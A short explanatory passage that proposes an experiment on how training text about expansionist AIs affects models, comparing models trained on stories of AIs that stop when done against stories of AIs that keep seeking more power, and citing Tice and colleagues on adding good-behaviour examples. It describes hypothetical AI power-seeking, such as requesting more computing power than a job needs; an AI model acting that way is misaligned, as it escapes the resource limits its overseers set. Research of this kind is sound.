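To test how expansionist text affects AI models, researchers could train two models on different sets of documents, both showing AIs that always obey. The AIs in the first set would finish their tasks and stop, while those in the second would keep asking for more power and getting permission to use it. The researchers could then compare how much computing power each model requests for the same job. If the second model requested more, developers could try adding accounts of AIs that stop when they have enough. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AIs behaving well worked better than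 removing discussion of AI.
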